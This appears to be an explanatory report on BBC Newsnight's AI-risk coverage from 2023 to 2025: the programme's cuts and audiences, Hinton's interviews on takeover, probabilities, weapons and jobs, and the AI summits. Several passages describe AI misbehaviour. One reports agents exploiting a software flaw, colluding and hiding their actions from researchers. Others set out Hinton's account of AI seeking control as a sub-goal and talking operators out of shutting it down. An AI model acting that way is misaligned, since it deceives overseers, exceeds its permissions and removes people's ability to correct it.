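# BBC Newsnight's coverage of AI risk on YouTube, 2023–2025

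## What is Newsnight, and how does its AI coverage reach YouTube?

Newsnight is a current-affairs programme that the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, has shown on BBC Two since January 1980. It features interviews, debate and analysis of the day's news. From 2023 to 2025 it normally aired live at 10.30pm every weeknight. The BBC also uploads some of the programme's interviews, debates and reports to YouTube as separate clips.

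Some of the clips from those years cover the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In May 2024 the programme interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI and now warns about their risks. Other items covered government summits, regulation, jobs and weapons.

### The events behind the coverage

Most of this coverage stems from large language models, AI systems that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. The success of ChatGPT, which runs on one, prompted public warnings from AI researchers and then a series of international summits. The dates below include the two on which Newsnight changed.

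| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | The American company OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, publishes an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months |
| 1 May 2023 | Hinton's departure from Google becomes public |
| 30 May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
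| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park |
| 29 November 2023 | The BBC announces a shorter Newsnight without its own reporting team |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and Britain host the second summit, in Seoul |
| 28 May 2024 | Newsnight's new format begins |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France hosts the third summit, in Paris |

People who warn about AI often fear quite different things. The largest fear is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The usual argument is that superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could lead to a takeover, in which AI systems take control from humans against their wishes.

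Other fears don't depend on such powerful AI. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human decision each time, can be a fairly simple machine. People may lose their jobs to software that does office work, which is why universal basic income (a regular, equal payment by the state to everyone, whatever their income or work) comes up in discussions of AI. The Bletchley summit concentrated on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A minister who used the phrase in 2023 therefore meant weaker systems than one who used it in 2025.

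### The 2023 cuts and the new format

Four weeks after the Bletchley summit, the BBC announced that Newsnight would drop its investigative films and become a half-hour programme of interviews, debate and discussion. Deborah Turness, then chief executive of BBC News, admitted she had at first doubted whether the programme could stay on air. In *Changes in BBC News*, Turness (2023) argued that it no longer made sense to keep a reporting team for one programme with "a small and declining audience".

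BBC News reported in *BBC's Newsnight to be cut back as part of savings plan* that the programme's team would shrink from 57 people to 23. In *How to fix Newsnight*, a newsletter piece from early 2024, the journalist James O'Malley described a fall in its annual budget from £8m to £3m. These figures are consistent with Newsnight presenter Mark Urban's complaint that the programme was losing more than half of its staff and budget.

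Accounts differ on how much airtime Newsnight lost. BBC News reported a cut of ten minutes. Tobitt (2023), in Press Gazette's *34 jobs cut on Newsnight as it becomes interview and discussion show*, reported a cut of a third, from 45 minutes to 30. The smaller figure looks more accurate, at least if the slot had not changed since 2018, when Press Gazette's *First episode of ITV's Peston beats BBC Newsnight* reported that the programme ran for 40 minutes, from 10.30pm to 11.10pm.

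Citing what viewers had told the BBC, Turness said on Radio 4's Today programme that the audience valued Newsnight's conversation but did not give it credit for its investigations, according to BBC News' *Newsnight* report. Turness said good stories were stuck "at the edge of BBC News" and gave the example of a Newsnight story about NHS whistleblowers from that week, which Turness said Today had not picked up. Newsnight's investigations editor had discussed it on Today at 6.45 that morning. The mistake doesn't refute the general point, but it suggests that Newsnight's reporting was picked up more widely than Turness said.

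The change affected how Newsnight could cover AI. The old programme could send a reporter to film, say, a laboratory or an office that was replacing staff with software, and then have studio guests argue about what the reporter had found. The new one had lost its own reporters and relied on a presenter, guests who accepted an invitation, and whatever specialists it could borrow from the rest of BBC News. The same package of changes created posts elsewhere in BBC News for correspondents and reporters covering AI, so there were going to be more specialists to borrow.

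Interviews also need preparation, and for them the loss of staff may have mattered more than the loss of films. Emily Maitlis, whose 2019 interview with Prince Andrew is among the programme's most famous, said it could not have happened in Newsnight's new format, and pointed to the research the team had put into it. A presenter questioning an AI scientist needs some of the same help, because a confident forecast is hard to challenge on the spot without it.

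Two days after the announcement, Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) made a harsher prediction. It argued that without films to examine an issue, the programme would only need guests for "both sides of the argument", and viewers could expect flat-earthers to debate astrophysicists. The comparison doesn't fit AI risk well, because eminent AI researchers disagree about takeover, whereas astrophysicists agree about the shape of the Earth. A debate between two such researchers accurately reflects the state of their field. The BBC's rule of due impartiality calls for fair treatment to a degree suited to the subject and the type of programme, which allows such a debate without obliging the BBC to book guests with discredited views. The critic's concern is more justified for claims a debate can't settle. If two guests spend eight minutes contradicting each other about what a system can do,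 a viewer who hasn't seen it at work has little to judge by except their manner and reputation.

Newsnight still did some reporting outside the studio. It kept a political editor, and in October 2025 it broadcast live from a by-election in Caerphilly. But the format changed between the Bletchley and Paris summits. The Hinton interview aired in the last weeks of the old format, almost six months after the cuts were made public.

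### How many people watch

Newsnight's television audience had been falling for years, though perhaps from a somewhat lower level than people remember. O'Malley wrote that the programme had around a million viewers a night a decade earlier and about 300,000 by early 2024. To support the first number, O'Malley cited the 1.1 million who watched Jeremy Paxman's last show as presenter, in June 2014, which was an unusual night. The Independent reported averages of 867,000 for 2008 and 579,000 for 2015. Press Gazette reported that a single edition in September 2018 averaged 344,000 viewers and peaked at 600,000.

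Newsnight's audience grew after the relaunch, but it is hard to say by how much. The Telegraph reported in March 2025 that the programme was averaging 500,000 viewers over a week-long period, a third more than before the reform. That implies about 375,000 for the old format, well above O'Malley's 300,000, so the Telegraph's figure probably includes something extra, such as catch-up viewing. Victoria Derbyshire, the main presenter, put the audience for 28 February 2025 at over a million, but that was the night of Donald Trump's row with Volodymyr Zelensky in the Oval Office, so the increase was probably due more to the news than to the format. In August 2026 the BBC was still claiming a significant increase in audiences since the change, but it gave no number (Hibbs, 2026, *BBC "proud" of Newsnight success as staff voice concerns over axe*).

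The main BBC News channel on YouTube had 20.2 million subscribers and 7.56 billion views across 34,275 videos on 6 November 2026, after the period this report covers, according to the analytics company vidIQ (2026). That is an average of about 220,000 views per video, which is below the television audiences of 300,000 and 500,000 reported for Newsnight in early 2024 and March 2025. However, the two measures aren't directly comparable. A television average is the number of people watching at a typical moment of the programme, while a YouTube view may come from someone who left after a minute, and a few very popular videos raise the mean. Newsnight also has its own YouTube channel, but no dated subscriber count has been found for it.

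### From broadcast to clip

Someone at the BBC makes each clip by choosing an item from the night's programme, deciding where it begins and ends, and writing a title. The clip may leave out the presenter's introduction, as well as an earlier report or opposing guest. YouTube shows the upload date, which can be later than the broadcast date.

Newsnight often relies on a single line from the guest to attract viewers to a clip. In May 2025 the programme's Bluesky account promoted a YouTube clip of Lord Mandelson, then Britain's ambassador in Washington, talking about Trump and trade deals. The post opened with Mandelson's story of Trump calling him good-looking. It didn't misquote him, but someone who saw only the post would have had an odd idea of the interview. Similarly, if an AI researcher talks for ten minutes about regulation and thirty seconds about extinction, the post might feature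 only the remarks about extinction.

Newsnight's clips also moved between YouTube channels during the period. The programme opened its own channel in 2013, but the BBC stopped updating it in September 2020 and put the clips on the main BBC News channel instead. AI items from the spring of 2023 and the week of the Bletchley summit are therefore mixed in with everything else that BBC News uploaded. The BBC revived the Newsnight channel in May 2024, the month of the relaunch. By 2026 it had renamed the channel BBC Politics and was using it for several programmes, so the later clips now appear under that name.

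Guests and their organisations also publish versions of Newsnight items. In May 2023 the left-wing outlet Novara Media reposted an appearance by one of its own journalists under the title "Ash Sarkar Bodies The Royals on BBC Newsnight", which is much more partisan than anything the BBC would have written. Such copies can preserve an item that is otherwise hard to find, but whoever titles and cuts them has a stake in how the guest comes across.

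### What survives, and what people mistake for Newsnight

Full editions don't stay public for long. The Grantham Research Institute's *BBC Newsnight interview COVID-19 and climate change* (2020), a guest institution's note about one item, included a warning that clips on the programme's website would be available only briefly and perhaps not outside Britain. By late 2025 the BBC was keeping whole editions on iPlayer, its streaming service, for about a year. The *Newsnight* page on Beebs, an independent listings site, covers the twenty editions from 20 October to 14 November 2025, the last of which was due to leave iPlayer on 14 November 2026.

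For most of those evenings, only a title, a date and a sentence or two of description remain. None of the twenty entries mentions AI, while six have Prince Andrew in the title. The descriptions seldom go beyond the lead story, so Newsnight may still have covered AI during those four weeks. The entry for 22 October 2025, when hundreds of public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, is about whether MPs would question Prince Andrew. It doesn't indicate whether the programme discussed the superintelligence statement later in the half-hour.

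This makes any count of Newsnight's AI items unreliable. The clips still on YouTube are the ones somebody chose to upload, so they probably over-represent famous guests and striking claims. The BBC doesn't routinely publish transcripts of the programme, so the usual sources for a guest's exact words are the clip itself, YouTube's automatic captions, third-party transcripts and quotations in news stories. Guests' own pages can confirm an appearance, and sometimes its date, but they rarely include the presenter's questions.

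People can also credit Newsnight with things it never broadcast, because the BBC produces a great deal about AI, much of it under the same logo. Newscast is a daily BBC podcast that also appears on video, and AI Decoded is a regular strand about AI on the BBC's news channel. BBC News correspondents also record their own interviews for the website and the bulletins. Adam Fleming of Newscast and Christian Fraser of AI Decoded have both presented Newsnight, so the presenter is weak evidence of which programme a clip came from, as is the logo. An attribution is safe only where the BBC, the guest or someone speaking in the clip names the programme. Hinton talked to BBC News in May 2023, to Newsnight in May 2024 and to Radio 4's Today programme in December 2024, and a quotation that a website credits simply to "the BBC" could come from any of the three.

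## What did Geoffrey Hinton tell Newsnight, and how strong are his arguments?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who spent decades working on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between simple units. He helped popularise backpropagation, a method for working out how each weight should change to reduce the network's errors. In 1985 he co-invented the Boltzmann machine, an early neural network, according to Tom's Guide's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’s’ warnings about AI are getting serious attention* (2026). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

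Hinton spoke to Faisal Islam, the BBC's economics editor, for Newsnight in May 2024. This interview is easy to confuse with the one he gave BBC News in May 2023, after he left Google. The BBC uploaded a nine-minute clip of the Newsnight interview on 9 October 2024, the day after the Nobel announcement, but Hinton gave the interview five months earlier, so he isn't responding to the prize.

The fullest public text of the clip is a machine transcription on a Japanese blog, *Geoffrey Hinton : 大多数の AI 専門家は AI が人間の知性を超えると予想している* (2024). It doesn't identify the speakers, and it gets some words wrong, including Hinton's surname. Islam also wrote up the interview for the BBC website in *‘Godfather of AI’ says universal basic income is a good idea*, which a campaigning site later reposted. The article confirms the most important lines and also quotes things that aren't in the clip, including Hinton's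 explanation of why an AI system might want control.

### Understanding and shared knowledge

When Islam asked whether the existential threat was real, Hinton said yes and immediately turned to whether language models understand language. He said people who think the models just use statistical tricks are wrong. Researchers developed the early models as a theory of how the brain understands language, and Hinton thinks it is still the best theory available. He built one himself in the mid-1980s, a tiny network that learnt facts about family relationships by representing each person as a set of features.

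This history doesn't settle much, because a model that began as a theory of the brain could be good at language for other reasons, and Hinton conceded in the same answer that nobody knows in detail how either the brain or the model works. The best-known opposing view comes from the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, who in 2021 called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that stitch together likely sequences of words with no access to what the words mean. Hinton's reply, on the American programme 60 Minutes in 2023, was that nobody can predict the next word really well without understanding the sentence. He also said on the programme that because these systems understand, "we need to think hard about what's going to happen next", according to the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI*.

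But the danger may not depend on whether AI understands anything, since a system that can plan and deceive is dangerous either way. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton says in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) that the agents were told to exploit a software flaw, worked out how to collaborate, and then hid what they had done from the researchers. "Statistical tricks" is a poor description of that behaviour.

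Hinton's second argument was that copies of a network can share what they learn. Developers can run many copies of one network, show each copy different data, and combine the resulting changes in their weights. He asked Islam to imagine 10,000 people who each take a different degree and then share what they learnt, so that everyone ends up with 10,000 degrees. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections. They have to teach each other in words, which Hinton described to Lazarus of The Spectator in 2023 as "a slow and painful business".

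The mechanism is real, and it helps to explain why chatbots know so much. Hinton had overstated it a year earlier in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* (2023), where he said the copies share their knowledge "instantly", as if everybody automatically knew whatever one person had learnt. The pooling happens mostly while developers are training a model. A chatbot that learns something in one conversation doesn't normally pass it to the copies in other conversations. His Newsnight version, in which the degrees come first and the sharing happens afterwards, is closer to how it works.

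Pooling also explains breadth of knowledge better than depth of thought. Ten thousand degrees would make someone very well informed, but not a better thinker than their best teachers, and Hinton described the chatbots of 2024 as "a not very good expert at more or less everything". To argue that AI would get from there to superintelligence, he relied on the rate of progress and on other experts' opinions. He said almost every AI expert he knew expected AI to exceed human intelligence, which is evidence, though it comes only from people he knows.

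### Would AI try to take control?

Hinton said experts disagree about whether people could control such systems. A few, like his friend LeCun, think there will be no problem because people will set the goals and the machines will obey, while others are certain that AI will take over. Because opinions vary so widely, he thought it wise to be cautious, and he put the chance of a takeover at much more than 1%.

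LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had called the threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023, according to the technology site TechSpot's report on the Newsnight interview. His argument is better than the insult suggests. He argues that evolution gave humans a drive to dominate because they are social animals that compete for status, and that nobody has to build that drive into a machine. He has also said that AI "may actually save humanity from extinction", according to the Greek newspaper Proto Thema. If so, caution could also put people at risk, which Hinton's argument leaves out.

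Hinton's answer is that AI doesn't need a drive to dominate. He told Islam, in a passage missing from the clip, that AI could "develop a sub-goal of getting control". A sub-goal is something a system pursues because it helps with the task it was given, and control helps with almost any task. In May 2023 his nightmare was that someone like Vladimir Putin would give robots the ability to set their own sub-goals, but by 2024 he no longer thought the danger required a malicious person. In September 2026 he gave the example of an AI system that is told to reduce carbon dioxide and might decide that the simplest method is to get rid of people. He added that a really clever system would realise that nobody meant this.

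That last concession helps LeCun a little, since it suggests that greater intelligence could make a system better at following the intention behind an order. Hinton worries that a system could know what people want without caring about it. He also doubts that people could keep control through argument. In an interview with the radio station LBC, reported in Heren's *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans*, he compares humans facing advanced AI to three-year-olds facing an adult, who could easily persuade them.

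Neither man can prove the other wrong, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence. But Hinton asked on Newsnight for "huge resources" for finding out whether people can control AI before it becomes more intelligent than they are, and even someone who put the risk at 1% could accept that. Only a higher estimate, or more confidence in it, would justify halting development, and Hinton had said in May 2023 that he didn't think people should stop.

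### What the probabilities imply

Islam told Hinton that he had given a 10–20% risk of AI taking over. Hinton didn't dispute this, but guessed that the chance of having to "confront the problem of them trying to take over" was about a half, between five and 20 years from then.

The two figures can be consistent. If they cover the same period and every takeover requires an attempt, the chance of a takeover equals the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Dividing 10% and 20% by 50% shows that an attempt would have a 20% to 40% chance of success. Hinton didn't draw this inference, and the result changes a good deal under other assumptions. The 70%, the 25% and the "one takeover in four" below are illustrations, not anyone's estimates.

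| Assumption | Chance of an attempt | Chance of takeover through an attempt | Implied chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same period, and every takeover needs an attempt | 50% | 10–20% | 20–40% |
| The takeover figure covers a longer period, in which an attempt is more likely | 70% | 10–20% | 14–29% |
| "Confront the problem" includes cases where people prevent any attempt | 25% | 10–20% | 40–80% |
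| One takeover in four happens without an attempt | 50% | 7.5–15% | 15–30% |

There is some reason to take the second row seriously. Hinton gave no period for his 10–20% estimate on Newsnight, but in December 2024 Proto Thema (2024) reported his warning under a headline about the next 30 years. The last row covers a more gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until people have no control left for the machines to take.

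It isn't always clear what the 10–20% refers to, either. Islam applied it to takeover, while Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, applies it to AI wiping out humanity. A takeover that left people alive would count only under Islam's reading. The figure is also uncertain. When CBS asked Hinton in March 2023 for the chance of extinction, he laughed and said it was between 0 and 100%, according to a forum post with the fuller quotation, *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. By April 2025 his estimate was 10–20%, but Fortune reported that he called it a "wild guess".

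Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected in September 2026 that the number is "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants precision before acting, since a passenger doesn't need to know whether the risk is 8% or 12%, but it is not a reason to think the risk is nearer 10% than 0.1%. Hinton has no equivalent of a bus company's accident records to support his estimate, only the argument about sub-goals and the disagreement among experts.

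### Competition and military use

Islam asked whether technology companies were relaxing about safety to win the race. Hinton said he didn't know about companies in general, but that Google had held back its large chatbots because it feared for its reputation if they told lies. Once Microsoft had put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, he said, Google "had no choice". He concluded that competition would speed up development and leave too little effort for safety.

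Hinton's account is first-hand, and it is more credible because he had praised Google when he left. But it is a single case, and Google held back because it feared embarrassment. Competition doesn't always weaken that fear, because a company whose product does something alarming can lose customers to a rival. The risk of losing customers is less effective at deterring companies from a danger that no customer has experienced yet.

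By September 2026 OpenAI and SpaceX had backed a call from their rival Anthropic to slow the development of frontier models. This seems more likely to support Hinton's argument than to refute it, because companies that felt free to slow down alone wouldn't need their rivals to agree. But it also suggests that competitors can agree to hold back. Ma reports that Hinton considered the offer better than nothing and thought governments should have independent evaluators test the models.

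He has also changed his mind about what competition with China means for slowing AI development. In 2023 he told the BBC that a pause would be difficult because China would "just get a big lead". In November 2026 he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that he wasn't convinced by Anthropic's argument for pressing on in case China gets there first. Kennedy places him firmly among those who want to slow down.

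Hinton told Islam that all current AI legislation, including Europe's, had "a little clause" exempting military applications. He was right about Europe. The European Union's AI Act, which its member governments approved that same month, doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024, also excludes national defence.

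Hinton went too far in saying that governments aren't willing to restrict their own uses of AI. The laws of war still apply to an army that uses AI. A 2023 Pentagon directive required that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and TechSpot noted that, weeks before the interview, the United States had pledged never to put AI in control of its nuclear weapons. The directive and the pledge are weaker than a statute because the government can withdraw them, so Hinton is right if "restrict" means binding law.

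Islam asked what would happen if democracies held back and Russia and China didn't. Hinton agreed that any limits had to be international, and pointed out that the agreement on chemical weapons has worked quite well. He expected nothing similar for AI until "very nasty things have happened". The comparison may be too hopeful. Chemical weapons need factories and stockpiles that inspectors can visit, and many armies had come to see them as not much use. But armies want autonomous drones, which can look exactly like remotely piloted ones because the difference is in the software.

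Hinton was careful to distinguish this risk from takeover, so accepting LeCun's view of takeover is not a reason to dismiss what Hinton said about "robot soldiers".

### Jobs and basic income

Hinton expected AI to take "lots of mundane jobs" and many mid-level intellectual ones. He said the productivity gain should be good news, but under present systems the money would go to the rich and not to the people who lost their jobs. He said this would widen inequality and help right-wing populists win elections. Asked what a young person should study, he said he didn't know, but suggested plumbing because machines are still bad at physical manipulation.

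The usual objection is that new technology creates jobs as well as destroying them, and LeCun has said that job losses from AI won't be permanent. Hinton replies that this time people "won't have other jobs to go to" (quoted in TRANSCEND's *Godfather of AI Predicts Total Breakdown of Society*), because an AI system as clever as a person could do the new jobs too. His argument holds only once AI matches people at nearly everything. Until then, people who lose their jobs may still be able to move into work that AI does badly, and Hinton's own advice about plumbing assumes that some will.

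Evidence from 2026 supports a milder version of his forecast. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. It also found that hiring of young people had fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). So some of young workers' trouble probably has other causes.

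Call centres offer a narrower test. According to Ma (2025), Hinton said in December 2025 that AI could already replace jobs there and would be able to replace "many, many jobs" in 2026. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs (October 2026) reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide employment in the industry was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The direction fits his forecast, but 5.3% in almost three years is far from the disappearance of an occupation. However, Hinton was predicting what AI would be able to do, not how many workers employers would actually replace.

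It is unclear what Hinton said about driving. The transcript reads, "Driving, that's not going to go. Autonomous. No, that's hopeless." Islam was probably suggesting that driving jobs would go, and Hinton was probably replying that driverless cars had been "slower than expected", the words that come next. Islam's article doesn't clarify this because it omits the exchange. If Hinton did call autonomous driving hopeless, the remark soon looked wrong, because by 2025 the American company Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. "Slower than expected" is still fair, since a taxi service in a few cities hasn't put most drivers out of work.

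None of this tests his claim about who gets the money. That depends on taxes and ownership as much as on technology, and universal basic income is one way to change it. Hinton said people in Downing Street had consulted him and he had told them it was a good idea. A government spokesman told the BBC there were "no plans" to introduce it.

Critics in Islam's article object that a universal basic income would be extremely costly, would take money from public services and might not reduce poverty. Paying £100 a week, which is too little to live on, to each of Britain's roughly 54 million adults would cost about £280bn a year before any savings on other benefits. That is more than a fifth of all public spending. If AI made the country much richer, the state could more easily afford this, but it would still have to collect the money. The economist Ioana Marinescu told Rogelberg (2026) that the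 people who gain from AI may ask afterwards why they should pay for everyone else's problems.

Hinton had a different reservation about basic income. It would stop people starving and pay their rent, he said, but many get their self-respect from their job, and a payment doesn't replace that. Retired people and full-time parents show that self-respect can come from elsewhere, although society doesn't regard them as having failed to find work. The best-known American trial gave participants either $1,000 or $50 a month for three years. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that those on the larger sum worked a little over an hour less per week. This can't settle the point, because those people could still find jobs if they wanted them, and Hinton was talking about people who couldn't. He didn't suggest a remedy for them in his interview with Islam.

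### The January 2026 interview

Hinton returned to Newsnight in January 2026, this time with Paddy O'Connell and in the new half-hour format. No full transcript appears to be public. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary with quotations, is the most detailed account. NDTV's *'Makes Me Very Sad'* independently quotes some of the main lines.

Hinton's mood had changed most. In 2024 he had told Islam he was "very pleased" that the world was beginning to take the existential threat seriously. Now he was "very sad" that people weren't taking the dangers seriously enough. His timetable had hardly changed, as he expected superintelligence in about ten years, within his earlier range of five to 20.

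He also talked to O'Connell about coexisting with AI, whereas with Islam he had talked about whether people could control it. He said that if people create AI systems that don't care about them, the systems "will probably wipe us out". This matches his proposal at the time that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts, which he explained to Zhao (2025) in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. A mother is more capable than her baby and still looks after it. The aim is for people to survive even if they lose control, but nobody yet knows how to build such an instinct or check that it is genuine. Hinton did not consider switching the machine off a solution, because a superintelligent system could talk the person in charge out of doing it.

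On jobs he had a new argument, which he had already made in Ma (2025), *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*. He said large companies are spending about a trillion dollars on data centres and chips and can't earn that back from subscriptions, so they have to sell tools that replace workers. Earning back a trillion dollars in five years would take about 830 million subscribers paying $20 a month, even before running costs. That would be very hard to reach, but the argument isn't decisive, because businesses will also pay for tools that help their existing staff produce more.

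Hinton was more hopeful about China than he had been in his interview with Faisal Islam. He thought the United States and China would still compete over weapons and cyberattacks, but would cooperate on preventing AI from taking over from people because neither wants that to happen. He compared this to the United States and the Soviet Union cooperating to prevent nuclear war.

In O'Connell's interview, Hinton also admitted that an earlier forecast had been wrong. In 2016 he had predicted that AI would be reading all medical scans within five years, and he now said he had been off by a factor of two, or maybe three. The same error would turn his ten-year forecast for superintelligence into 20 or 30 years.

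## How did Newsnight cover the AI summits, regulation and jobs?

Apart from the Hinton interviews, only two Newsnight items on AI risk from 2023 to 2025 have been found. They are a clip about military AI and an interview with the economist Daron Acemoglu, both from the week of the Paris summit in February 2025. Newsnight probably broadcast more, since AI was so often in the news. The Paris summit followed earlier ones in a series that Britain had started, but Britain refused to sign the main statement there.

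### Bletchley Park, November 2023

A week after the summit, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for it, told MPs that its achievements included the Bletchley declaration, a shared statement of what frontier AI is and what its risks are (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). All 28 countries that attended had signed it, including the United States and China. He said they had also agreed to produce a scientific report under Yoshua Bengio, loosely inspired by the work of the UN's climate panel, and that there would be two more summits.

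A smaller group of governments reached an agreement with nine leading AI companies to test the next generation of models for extreme risks before release. Clifford said the companies shouldn't do this alone because a private company doesn't know enough about the worst biological and cyber threats to test for them properly. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, but it had no serious competitor at the time, and Clifford expected commercial pressure to make such long delays less likely. The agreement was voluntary, so the same pressure could lead a company to ignore it.

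China took no part in the testing agreement. Clifford said there had been no disagreement, because Chinese AI companies didn't serve customers outside China and Western ones didn't serve customers inside it. Aaron Bell, an MP on the committee, pointed out that this could change. It did in January 2025, when a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

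Clifford had helped run the summit, so he was not a neutral judge of it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and also defended the summit, in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He conceded that the declaration and the testing agreement both contained little detail. But he thought governments had failed to hold this kind of conversation about the internet, and that people were still suffering cyberattacks and other harms as a result.

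Martin also said that some participants at Bletchley feared extinction, while others, including Meta's delegation, thought the dangers fairly mild. He put himself in between, with those who see AI as a set of separate and manageable problems. He worried that talk of extinction would divert effort from these problems, as warnings of a "Cyber 9/11" had once diverted governments from the software flaws that criminals were using every day. His warning about priorities is useful, but a false alarm about one technology is weak evidence about another. Efforts to address the two kinds of risk also overlap more than Martin implies, since a government that tests whether a model can help someone plan a cyberattack is working on a danger he takes seriously.

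Other critics objected to the agenda. Before the summit, one academic in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* complained that by concentrating on frontier AI, governments were letting companies determine what could be regulated. Gina Neff, who ran a technology research centre at Cambridge, said that most people's concerns, such as digital skills and working with AI tools, were not on the agenda, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Clifford told MPs that the discussions had covered bias, misinformation and election interference. That partly answers the complaint about neglecting present harms, but not Neff's point about work.

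There is no confirmed Newsnight item from the Bletchley summit.

### Seoul, May 2024

In Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. Each agreed to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Ten countries and the European Union also agreed to build a network of public institutes that test AI.

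The companies' promise was more specific than anything in the Bletchley declaration, but each company could set its own limits and faced no penalty for breaking the promise. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking it by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without publishing full details of the safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and the dispute is hard to resolve because the promise is vague.

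The only Newsnight item on AI known from that month is Faisal Islam's interview with Hinton, which wasn't a report on the summit.

### Paris, February 2025

France called its event the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to jobs, investment, energy and the public benefits of AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a non-binding statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but Britain and the United States did not. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

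AI: The New Frontier's *Vive la France* summarised the British government's reasons for not signing the Paris declaration as a lack of practical clarity about global governance and concerns about national security. The complaint about clarity was fair but doesn't explain much, because Britain had signed and promoted the Bletchley declaration, which Clifford had admitted was also "relatively high-level". National security is a more convincing reason. Three days after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on matters such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias.

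Many people suspected that Britain just wanted to stay close to Donald Trump's new administration, but Downing Street denied it. *Weekly Roundup (February 12, 2025)* (2025), a commentary from the day after the summit, argued that the United States didn't want to join anything multilateral, whereas Britain may have disliked the shift to a wider range of safety issues. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, which is weak evidence that it wasn't just copying Washington. Still, it could have had a genuine objection and also been glad to please an ally.

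### The clip on military AI

Newsnight uploaded its clip on military AI on 11 February, the last day of the summit. The guest's name is unconfirmed. There is no public transcript, so the guest's main claim and the presenter's questions are unknown.

The subject was topical. The French defence ministry had held talks on military AI in Paris the day before, according to *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, a note by the Dutch think tank HCSS. Google had also just removed a section of its AI principles that prohibited military use. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, defended the decision in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), saying "Our values and our intent has not changed" and that the benefits would have to "substantially outweigh the risks of harm".

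That is a much looser rule than a ban. Outsiders can usually tell whether a company with a ban has accepted a weapons contract, but they can't check how a company without one weighs benefits against harms in private. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the change "unfortunate" in The Standard's *AI risks*, and wanted "cast-iron guarantees" that AI systems would not cause mass harm. Developers don't fully understand how today's large language models behave, so they can't give such a guarantee, and requiring one would in practice keep these models out of most weapons.

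When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to keep the laboratory's technology out of military use. Newsnight showed a film with Hassabis on 2 October that year, followed by a live discussion, which one of the participants later transcribed as *Newsnight 02/10/2014 10:30pm (live)*.

The danger of military AI depends a good deal on what armies use it for. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke found swarms of autonomous weapons concerning but unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, because they would be hard to produce in large enough numbers and would cost too much compared with existing weapons of mass destruction. The researchers were more worried about AI's effects on nuclear weapons. A swarm could still kill a great many people without causing a global catastrophe, which is closer to what Hinton meant when he warned Newsnight about robot soldiers.

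### Acemoglu on AI and democracy

Daron Acemoglu is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics for work on how institutions affect prosperity. He gave BBC Newsnight an interview while at the Paris summit, according to his research centre's page on it, dated 12 February 2025. The title is "Nobel prize winner on threat of AI dictators and Big Tech's risk to democracy". The page doesn't name the presenter, and no transcript appears to be public, so it isn't clear how hard Newsnight challenged him. Acemoglu also appeared in Paris with the BBC presenter Jo Coburn, at an event listed in Project Syndicate's *AI Action Summit*, and a recording of that would be easy to mistake for Newsnight.

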